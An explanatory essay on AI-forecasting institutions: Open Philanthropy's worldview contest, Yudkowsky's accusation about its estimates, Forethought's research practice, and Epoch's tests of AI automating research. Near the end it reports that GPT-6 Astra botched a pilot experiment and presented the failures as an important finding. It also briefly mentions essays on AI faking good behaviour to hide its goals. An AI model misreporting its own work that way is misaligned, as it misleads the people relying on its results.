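In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its assumptions about AI. Beckstead, by then at the fund, thought better answers could change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. His own probabilities relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports, which had thus influenced a second large funder. He considered Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall, and his view of how much computation AI would need was similar to Cotra's.

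| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore review some entries separately and could award prizes of its own. Within two months, FTX had filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff had resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

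Open Philanthropy stepped in so that the entrants' work would not be wasted. When *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a smaller replacement, one reader asked for judges from outside effective altruism, fearing that it was becoming an echo chamber. Jason Schukraft, a philosopher who had come to the foundation from Rethink Priorities, later said that it had considered outside judges but decided against them. The aim was to change the staff's minds, and an outsider would find it harder to represent the staff's point of view. He shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the staff's basic worldview, and thought the judges might fail to recognise a good point from anyone else.

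Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on either how likely AGI is by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe is, if AGI arrives by 2070, because humans lose control of it. The judges were anonymous staff from both the global health and the long-term sides of the foundation. After a blind check that each entry was in good faith, they would choose at least 24 finalists and then the winners. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts.

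The judges already disagreed a great deal. Their probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures that would have earned an entrant $500,000 from the Future Fund. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the one between the fund's thresholds for that question. Yet the announcement also described the foundation's published work on AI, including Cotra's, Carlsmith's and Davidson's, as broadly representing the panel's views.

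The contest drew 135 entries, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
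| $37,500 | David Wheaton | By default, AI is less than 1% likely to fake good behaviour to hide other goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating AI risk from comparable classes of events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects forecasts of AI risk |

The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which the foundation called the best recent challenge to its own AI worldview.

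A reader took the winning essays as a sign that the foundation was now less worried, and asked how much it had changed its mind. Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said the staff had asked for the best challenges to their worldview, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were. He gave no figures for changes in any judge's probabilities. He also advised against treating the foundation as having a single view. While recruiting for a new team, he repeated that the foundation had no house view on timelines or the probability of doom, and suggested that the team might start surveying senior staff on these questions.

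### Yudkowsky's accusation

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, did not think the lack of an official view settled the matter. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative, and that any funding for MIRI, the institute he co-founded, would depend on views like theirs. He accused the foundation of reaching bad estimates through invalid reasoning, basing its funding on them, and promoting them to the detriment of more alarmed views.

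He asked people to prove him wrong with evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It had to show that people who expected AGI in less than 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over the foundation's money or publicity. He would not count evidence that the foundation merely tolerated dissent, or its public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a passenger in an expensive suit interrupting a call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week.

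His accusation contains three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the estimates were wrong, that they steered grants, and that institutional pressure shaped them.

### Whether the estimates were wrong

Cotra's median looks about twenty years too late, and Karnofsky came close to conceding the same about his own. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he listed the probabilities he had published in 2021 and the range he would have considered reasonable for someone else.

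| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

By December 2025 he thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he said he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that turned out better, and named Daniel Kokotajlo as one of them.

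Yudkowsky's charge had included effective altruists in Oxford, so Toby Ord looked up an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had asked well-known members of staff, though not Bostrom, to draw their probability of AGI over time without seeing each other's curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, and six of the eight expected AGI well within 30 years.

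Eight colleagues are a small sample, and their good result may be partly luck, but their curves pointed to a date 16 years earlier than the median Cotra reached three years later with a far more elaborate model. The exercise is good evidence against what Yudkowsky said about timelines in Oxford. It is weaker evidence against what he said about risk, because Ord's published estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, still within the range Yudkowsky objected to. It is also not evidence about who controlled money at Open Philanthropy.

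Matthew Barnett, a commenter, defended Cotra's date using her own definition of transformative AI, which involves explosive economic growth. He still didn't expect that growth until around 2045. It hasn't happened yet, so nobody can judge her median by that definition. But Barnett's defence doesn't apply to her figure for algorithmic progress, which was too low regardless of when the growth begins.

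Carlsmith's 5% is even harder to score. He had raised it to above 10% by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. That August, Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Both men had therefore rejected the 5% figure by Yudkowsky's own cut-off date. Yudkowsky replied that this was still not a helpful thing to say on a sinking ship.

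### Whether they steered grants

Yudkowsky's best evidence is his memory of what staff told him about MIRI's chances. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre that the foundation funded, partly supported him. The researcher wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the researcher doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because AI safety donors nearly always want to act on the more urgent scenarios, where they have more influence.

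Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further, saying that most of the foundation's AI safety money seemed to him to have been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He argued that staff would have made very different grants if they had chosen them assuming timelines of more than 30 years and a risk below 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence about timelines but admitted he had offered none about risk.

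A foundation may still have reason to make grants urgently even if its median forecast for AI's arrival is late. As an invented example, suppose a grant does five times as much good if AI arrives by 2036 as it does if AI arrives later.

| Chance of AI by 2036 | Value from early arrival | Value from later arrival | Share from early arrival | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 47% | 1.6 |
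| 50% | 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 | 83% | 3.0 |

With Cotra's 15% probability that AI arrives early, almost half the value of the grant comes from that possibility, so a funder would have good reason to plan for it even though the median date is decades away. But raising the probability to 50% nearly doubles the grant's value, which is a reason to spend more on AI and less on other causes. The replies to Yudkowsky mostly concern which AI work the foundation chose. They leave open whether it would have spent more on AI overall if its staff had expected AI sooner.

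Karnofsky said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also disputed that accurate forecasters would have made better grants. By his account, many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and less effort on policy. Some wanted the foundation to treat the amount it gave away as a target. He thought following that advice would often have made things worse, even if their timelines were right. His distinction between accurate forecasting and good grantmaking is reasonable, but he is judging his own decisions, and outsiders have no record of the planning he describes.

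William MacAskill also had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading researchers had argued for timelines of five years, and that those who expected 10 to 20 years included close advisers to the foundation's staff.

Neither side identified a grant that the foundation made or refused because of Cotra's date or Carlsmith's 5%. Grantmakers also wanted little of the research that Bernard's team produced, which makes it less likely that two reports determined their decisions. The estimates probably had little influence on which AI projects got money, but may have had more on how seriously other people took the danger. The former CHAI researcher remembered that some communities deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy's views, but attributed this more to the foundation's reputation for good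 thinking than to its money.

### Whether institutional pressure shaped them

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and let others engage with the reasoning, although he agreed that working at a large funder complicated matters for the researchers. Yudkowsky replied that they were earnest but had not understood how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing one's beliefs.

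Some evidence suggests that the foundation cared about appearances. A LessWrong commenter, citing the foundation's explanation of an early grant to MIRI, wrote that it had considered amounts from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest partly for the signal it would send. The commenter also repeated a rumour that academics had dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. Concern for respectability may therefore have affected a grant, but this doesn't show that it affected a forecast.

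Another commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. If the account is accurate, some people near the foundation were more alarmed than outsiders could tell, but they kept quiet to avoid encouraging a race rather than to look sensible.

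Yudkowsky also pointed to the contest, where all the prize money went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. Schukraft's explanation covers only part of this, because some judges put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and an essay arguing for 90% would have challenged every one of them. All six winners were sceptical, which would have had a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each had been equally likely to argue in either direction. But that figure means little unless we know how many of the 135 entries argued for greater danger, and how good they were. The contest also took place in 2023, so it is only indirect evidence about pressure on reports from 2020 and 2021.

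Other evidence counts against him. Someone at the foundation refused to tell the former CHAI researcher their view on a question, so that grantees would not adjust their beliefs to match. Friends could also have pushed the foundation's estimates towards earlier dates. In 2016 Karnofsky disclosed that the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were close friends and not a representative sample of researchers. If MacAskill is right about the timelines of the foundation's advisers, agreeing with them would have made Cotra's date earlier.

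Davidson's takeoff report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT came out, though the timing might look suspicious because the foundation published its shorter timelines two months after ChatGPT made them more respectable. Someone who helped build the model replied on LessWrong that the basic argument was in place by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, testing the results and responding to feedback.

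Yudkowsky suspected that superforecasters, too, could guess what answer the foundation wanted. A commenter pointed out that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had publicly predicted a $1 billion run in 2025. Forecasters trying to please the foundation would have moved closer to her figure. The foundation also had not specifically funded the tournament. Yudkowsky conceded that he should find it somewhat more likely that the forecasters had been honest and wrong.

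Cotra's method left room for pressure to affect the answer. Kokotajlo recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each number to the one he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model could produce either 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting with an intuition and choosing numbers to fit. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to do this, but said that working with the model had changed his own intuition. Nobody in the dispute produced a draft, message or instruction showing that a preference for a respectable date had affected Cotra's numbers.

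## Forethought: a small institute for macrostrategy

Open Philanthropy's researchers wrote mainly for one grantmaker, but Forethought has no equivalent client. Its staff choose most of their own questions, and it shares its findings with think tanks, AI companies, the general public and policymakers interested in transformative AI.

In October 2025 Forethought had nine people, six of them researchers. A year later it had nine researchers: two senior research fellows, five research fellows and two with the title of researcher. The other five staff run the organisation or help turn its ideas into action. In 2025 one of the researchers guessed that about 50 people worldwide gave much of their attention to this kind of work, but acknowledged that people are easy to miss in a field with no shared vocabulary.

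### A century of progress in a few years

Much of Forethought's work starts from its staff's view that once AI can substitute for human researchers, the world could go through a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, which 80,000 Hours lists as an example of recent macrostrategy, argues that people should therefore prepare now for many neglected challenges besides misalignment. Forethought's list of challenges includes new bioweapons, automated armies, superhuman persuasion, how to share the new wealth, and what rights to give digital minds.

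The argument depends on politics not speeding up as much as technology. If a government needs five years to agree on rules for a new weapon, and technological progress becomes ten times faster, those five years will bring as much change as fifty would have at the old pace. The rules may be obsolete before they take effect.

A researcher needs economics to estimate the speed-up, law and political science to judge how institutions would cope, and philosophy to decide which outcomes are worth aiming for. The economic estimate has the same weakness as Davidson's work on growth. If a medical trial still takes several years, a million AI researchers can design better drugs but cannot learn much sooner whether those drugs work. Progress might then be very fast in software but much slower in medicine, and governments would have more time for some of the challenges on the list than for others.

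80,000 Hours recommends the paper to people considering a career in macrostrategy, and interviewed William MacAskill, one of Forethought's two senior fellows, about a "century in a decade" on its podcast. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so this is weak evidence that the argument has persuaded people outside his circle. 80,000 Hours also gives macrostrategy research some of the credit for efforts to stop people using AI to engineer pandemics and to measure how far AI is disempowering people, and it traces Anthropic's current interest in AI welfare to earlier work by researchers such as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. None of these examples of the field's influence depends on this paper.

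Forethought has started working directly to get its ideas put into practice. By October 2025 it had hired Stefan Torges, now its head of strategic initiatives, to develop policy ideas and persuade AI companies to adopt safeguards that its researchers propose. A colleague said at the time that they were still working out how to do this and might not succeed.

### What the two grades must show

Forethought set different standards for the two grades in its autumn 2025 *(Senior) Research Fellow* listing. The table summarises them.

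| | Research fellow | Senior research fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Views on what matters most | Still developing them | Has them already, with ideas for research to pursue |
| Track record | Has thrown themselves into a project and done it well, in research or elsewhere | Has produced original research, particularly on poorly understood questions that cross disciplines |
| Independence | Works with senior fellows at first, with 20–50% of the time for their own ideas | Leads their own projects and perhaps a small team |
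| Usual salary in the UK | £80,000–105,000 | £130,000–150,000 |

Researchers at both grades have to write clearly and work without much guidance. Forethought also looked for visitors who could stay for 3 to 12 months, such as academics on sabbatical. It asked for no particular degree, and one researcher wrote publicly that credentials did not matter for the job and that people with unusual backgrounds would be especially welcome.

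Forethought offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful candidate for senior fellow whom it would not otherwise have found, and £5,000 for a research fellow. This makes sense given Open Philanthropy's experience in 2018, when three of its five hires might not have applied without encouragement. But the people most likely to hear about the bonus already know Forethought, and their friends probably do too.

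Two of the current fellows came from organisations that 80,000 Hours also lists as macrostrategy employers. Mia Taylor has a degree in mathematics and computer science and spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk, ending as interim research director (Forethought's *Mia Taylor*). Hazel Browne studied mathematics and economics and was a researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (Forethought's *Hazel Browne*). Forethought also trains newcomers. At MATS, Davidson meets trainees weekly and looks for clear writing and a good sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

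### From a draft to a publication

A typical project begins with someone reading and thinking about a question until they can write a reasonably coherent document. Colleagues comment on it, and the author revises it or starts again. The author and colleagues may also argue about it on Slack or work through a confusing point at a whiteboard. The institute holds optional seminars and discussions with visiting speakers, and asks outside researchers for feedback. The finished piece goes on the institute's website or Substack newsletter, sometimes with a podcast episode, and staff can get help with academic publication.

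Max Dalton, the director, manages most of the researchers and meets them weekly. One of them said the meetings helped with everything from choosing a project to turning messy diagrams into a presentable document. Junior staff criticise senior colleagues' drafts bluntly and may tell them that a proposal only works in extreme scenarios.

The process differs from Karnofsky's, in which the writer criticizes successive drafts alone and shows them to others only when he can no longer easily find faults. Early comments can save a researcher weeks on a bad idea, but they can also make colleagues' views more alike. The researcher who praised the feedback also felt drawn towards projects that colleagues would approve of, without always being sure they were the right ones.

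Collaboration does not always prevent wasted effort either. Soon after joining, the same researcher spent a while on a rough calculation comparing the value of macrostrategy with that of technical AI safety research. The researcher later considered the project misguided, partly because the two people working on it had not properly agreed on what they were doing. A colleague accepted that the collaboration had mostly failed, but pointed out that it had eventually led to a published post. The colleague added that most of Forethought's papers had several authors and that most of those collaborations had gone well.

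### An example: Tillman's essay on computing power

In November 2026, research fellow James Tillman published "Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling" in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. Test-time scaling means getting better answers from a trained model by letting it use more computation on each task, for example by reasoning for longer. Tillman asked whether this keeps working once a model uses more computation on a task than it ever did in training.

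A model trained to reason with at most 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) may be unable to make use of a million, or it may keep improving as it uses more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably couldn't do this, and that AI companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

His first definition compared the computation used on a task with the most that the model had used on any task in training. He noticed that a single unusually large task could distort this measure. If a training run had ten million tasks of 10^17 FLOP each and one of 10^21, the model would learn very little from the large task, yet by this definition a user who spent 10^21 FLOP would not be going beyond the training range.

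Tillman therefore sets the boundary, N, so that 99% of all training computation goes on tasks that use N or less. In the example, the large task accounts for only 0.1% of the total, so N stays at 10^17 and the user is spending 10,000 times as much. He then proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra computation stops helping. The slope, p, compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend, f, would predict for an amount of computation C:

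performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

If the trend predicts that a model's score will rise from 60 to 80, and it rises to 70, the slope is 0.5.

Without compute extrapolation, a company that wanted to use 10^24 FLOP on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient learning algorithm, would first have to train its model on many tasks of that size. A thousand of them would take 10^27 FLOP, ten times the 10^26 assumed earlier for training a leading model of 2026. With compute extrapolation, the company can train on tasks that need little compute and reserve large amounts for the problems it wants to solve. Tillman expects the most impressive AI capabilities to advance faster as a result, and companies to use enormous amounts of compute on single problems as they race each other.

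It would also make safety testing harder. If testers spend $100 on each attempt to make a model design a weapon and the model fails, they still don't know what it could do for someone who spends $1 million.

Tillman connects the idea to Cotra's forecast, in which the length of training examples was the largest source of uncertainty. Transformative AI could arrive sooner if models can learn from short tasks and then succeed at long ones. This kind of generalization would often be a case of compute extrapolation, but the two are different, since extra computation might improve performance on short tasks without helping on longer ones.

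The definitions are precise, but people outside the companies lack the data to apply them because, as Tillman acknowledges, they do not know how much computation a model used on each training task. He therefore has to infer from published results whether a model has gone beyond N, which an engineer with access to the records could measure. The older evidence is clearer but less relevant. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and kept improving with far more, but Tillman thinks this is much easier in a specialised system than in a general one.

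The day after the essay appeared, Forethought released a podcast episode in which Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher at the institute, discussed whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how this would affect nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. With nine researchers, the institute cannot have a specialist in every subject it covers, from neural networks to missile defence.

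### What the staff criticise

The 2025 job listing linked to informal comments by Forethought's staff, several of which were frank about the institute's weaknesses. The longest was from a researcher who had joined about a year earlier and liked working there, but thought the range of views was too narrow. The researcher thought much of the institute's work relied on a picture of AI taken from a few people with similar outlooks, including Carlsmith and researchers at Redwood Research.

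The researcher worried most about borrowed ideas that don't fit together. Someone might take one colleague's model of how an AI system pursues goals and another's model of how companies will use it, without noticing that they assume different kinds of AI. The researcher's example was proposals to make deals with AI systems that may secretly have their own goals, offering them something they want in return for cooperation. These proposals seemed to assume a lot about what such systems would be like. Predicting an AI system's behaviour from its incentives might also fail, as it often does for governments and large bureaucracies, which don't behave like a single person with a plan.

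A colleague agreed that most of the team had views somewhat like Carlsmith's, but thought they had mostly reached those views independently. Agreement among six people is stronger evidence if each has separate reasons than if they all trust the same essay. It is hard for outsiders, or even the researchers themselves, to tell which is the case, since the researchers read each other's drafts every week.

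The researcher was also concerned about the team's training. Colleagues seemed to know more about analytic philosophy, economic modelling and the style of research typical of effective altruism than about machine learning, physics, history, or practical work in policy and industry. They also tended to judge outcomes by how much well-being they contain, and gave less attention to rights, virtues and relationships. The colleague replied that some of the team had studied history or computer science or done machine learning experiments, and that staff often rejected the focus on well-being when they thought about it.

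MacAskill largely agreed about the gap in practical knowledge. He wanted to hire people immersed in empirical detail, named the energy scholar Vaclav Smil as one model, and said he wished he had more of this skill himself. He also worried that outsiders would see Forethought as his organisation and assume its staff had to share his views. He listed subjects the staff disagreed on, including the risk of AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, whether deals with AI systems make sense, and whether moral facts exist. These are real disagreements, but people can have all of them and still agree that superhuman AI is coming soon.

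A fellow who had been at Forethought for six weeks missed doing experiments, which had shown more quickly whether an idea was any good. To the fellow, macrostrategy sometimes felt like writing documents with no clear prospect of progress. The fellow also feared that Forethought was something of an echo chamber, whose members held unusual and closely related views about the future. A colleague thought insularity was not yet much of a problem but worried that it could become one, and wanted applicants from law, physics and political science.

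Staff also disagreed about how much to think about impact. One researcher thought constantly asking which project would do the most good could kill curiosity and lead people to satisfy their own need to feel useful instead of facing the situation honestly. Others thought the institute should think about impact more, because most work on the future of AI is poor and researchers can easily spend their time on interesting questions that don't matter. Events provide so little feedback that neither side can easily show its approach produces better research.

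### Whether to hire people who expect AI to change little

The criticism of narrow views led to an argument about whom Forethought should employ. The test case was the "AI as normal technology" school of thought, associated with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

One colleague agreed with about 80% of the case for more variety, but thought that hiring people with such different basic assumptions would be frustrating and unproductive because the team would have to keep reopening the same questions. The colleague suggested inviting such people for a week to find out exactly where they disagreed, and recruiting people who accepted that superhuman AI was possible and likely this century but disagreed about its timing and dangers.

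The researcher who had called for wider views partly agreed, and thought that projects that assumed AI would change little were outside Forethought's scope. But the researcher also thought that if that assumption proved right, the institute should be able to discover this and change its mission. The researcher also wanted people whose disagreement went deeper than dates and risks, because even ordinary words such as "alignment" can carry assumptions that everyone in the field has stopped noticing.

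Someone else disagreed that such projects were out of scope, because a sceptic could usefully study the governance of space, or write out the case that AI won't change much and answer the counterarguments. This person also didn't think the "normal technology" view meant that AI would have little effect. On that view, AI has its effects when people deploy it, which takes many steps after developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene even if the technology improves very quickly. That is compatible with some of what MacAskill had written, but it conflicts with the idea that fast technical progress will leave institutions little time.

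Another contributor had a shortlist of people they would be very excited to see at Forethought, including someone who rejected both an intelligence explosion and explosive growth. The contributor proposed asking whether a person and the team could do much more together than apart. By this test, many mainstream academics would be a poor fit whatever they think about AI, because they need to publish in journals.

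An institute can easily invite a critic for a week, and the critic might catch a mistake in a draft. Korinek improved Davidson's argument about growth after reading it as an outsider. But a visitor usually sees a question only after someone else has chosen it, while a colleague can object to the choice before the work begins. The case for a permanent sceptic is therefore strongest at an institute whose researchers choose their own questions.

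One reply pointed out that the researcher asking for more variety already provided some of it. By November 2026, Forethought no longer listed this researcher among its staff. The team had grown by then, but the new fellows' previous employers are only partial evidence of whether its range of views had widened.

### How much of this work AI models can do

If Forethought is right, AI will eventually replace researchers, including Forethought's own. Epoch AI has tested how close AI is to doing this, using tasks from Epoch's work. That work involves more data and less philosophy than Forethought's, and is probably easier to automate.

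In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. One was to move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. The AI moved part of the text but did badly on the footnotes. In Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho gave a 10% chance that AI would manage the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

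In the next, larger test, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short reports (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Mantell and Stewart report that the models fell short when designing experiments and interpreting results. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced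 no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that six newer models also failed to meet the staff standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

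A model can save time before it meets 100% of the requirements, but how much depends on how long its work takes to check. In a hypothetical example, a person could write a report with 20 requirements in ten hours. Checking a model's draft takes four hours, and fixing each failure takes one hour.

| Requirements the AI draft meets | Checking | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
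| 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 hours | None | 4 hours |

Even a perfect draft takes four hours to check if nobody knows that it is perfect. Checking is likely to take longer in macrostrategy, because a bad assumption about how governments will behave doesn't produce an error message.

AI did better in an experiment where computers could check the results. For twelve weeks, 936 AI agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote studies, posted them on a shared preprint server and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments involved small language models, so anyone could test a result by running the code (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The research was rigorous but less original than human work, and the agents still needed human guidance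 (Times Higher Education, *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 2026). Forethought would benefit from this kind of checking, but it mainly hires people to produce new ideas on questions that no program can settle.

More computation may not close this gap quickly. Tillman expects models to gain most from extra computation in subjects such as mathematics and hacking, where small steps forward are easy to recognise. He expects the gains to spread to other subjects as models get better at telling slightly good work from slightly bad. At Forethought, even experienced researchers disagree about which of their projects are worthwhile, so a model would have little to learn that skill from.

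80,000 Hours warns against assuming that macrostrategy will soon be easy to automate, because AI improves so unevenly. If AI can improve its own algorithms before it can do good macrostrategy, an intelligence explosion could begin while preparing for it still depends on a few dozen people.

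## Do generalists lack the depth their questions need?

A few dozen people cannot include a specialist in every field their questions involve. Critics question whether to trust the same kind of researcher on neurons one year and economic growth the next. Each version of their objection implies a different kind of mistake, so it helps to compare them with the mistakes the researchers made.

### Epistemic trespassing

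The best-known version of this objection comes from the philosopher Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*. A trespasser is someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

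For Ballantyne, expertise means having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions, which he calls hybridized questions, need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes geology and climate science as well as palaeontology. A palaeontologist who knows this but has never studied climate science has formed a judgement without some of the relevant evidence. Judgements formed that way are unreliable, so the palaeontologist has a reason to be less confident, even if their work on the fossils is faultless.

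Someone trespassing on another field might reply that it has nothing useful to add, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. They might instead claim to have conclusive evidence, but if the evidence were conclusive, the experts would have little reason to keep arguing. The most tempting reply is that good thinking skills apply in any field.

Psychologists have tested how far skills carry over to new problems. In a 1941 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. Skills seem to carry over best when the new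 problem has the same structure as the old one and the person recognizes this.

Employers hire generalist researchers for a general ability to weigh evidence, so these researchers depend heavily on that ability carrying over to new subjects. Ballantyne points out that advice such as "consider both sides" is hard to follow without background knowledge, because an outsider can't think of the alternatives an expert would. Karnofsky's habit of arguing each side in turn has this weakness, since he can include only the objections he has thought of or found.

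People who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. If generalists were unaware of every gap in their knowledge, reasoning transparency would fail where readers needed it most. Cotra is a partial counterexample, because she knew she had hardly studied algorithmic progress and told her readers so, but her warning did not correct her estimate.

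In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith takes Ballantyne's paper to mean that people should stay in their lane, and asks who gets to draw the lanes. Ballantyne's conclusion is milder. He suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. He objects to holding confident opinions on those questions, not to investigating them, and he accepts conditional claims. Davidson's central claim was conditional, about what standard growth models predict if AI can replace people.

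Ballantyne also suggests never trespassing alone. A researcher can check an answer with a colleague from the other field, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether that colleague's views are typical, a problem Carlsmith had with the neuroscientists he consulted.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, which means taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously. By that standard, Davidson did well on growth theory, where he accepted Korinek's correction, and worse on development economics.

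Advice to be less confident is harder to follow for someone who already answers in probabilities. If Carlsmith had trusted his 5% estimate less, he would not have known whether to raise or lower it. One option was to give a wider range, which he did. Cotra gave a wide range for the computation AI would need, but not for algorithmic progress, where she needed one. Specialists can be overconfident too, as Thorstad, a professional philosopher, arguably was about one of Carlsmith's premises.

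### Publishing outside peer review

About ten members of the effective altruism movement wrote *Doing EA Better* (2023) after the collapse of FTX. They complained that the movement prioritises work without peer review, often short blog posts by prominent members with little relevant expertise. They said such authors often ignore existing scholarship, don't consult experts, and reach conclusions that specialists would consider fringe. They argued that these posts are no substitute for studies that have gone through review by outside specialists or a "genuinely equivalent" process. Thorstad has also criticised the movement for publishing outside peer review.

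The charge that generalists don't consult experts doesn't fit the best-known reports well. Carlsmith interviewed neuroscientists about the brain, and economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth. But a journal editor chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish until the author has answered them. Open Philanthropy arranged the reviews of its own staff's work and could publish it regardless of what the reviewers wrote, and Davidson was free to reject any objection he found unconvincing.

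In return, readers could see the objections, which most journals keep confidential. A journal would also have struggled to review some of these reports as a whole. Cotra's forecast combined machine learning, neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, so each reviewer could have assessed only part of it.

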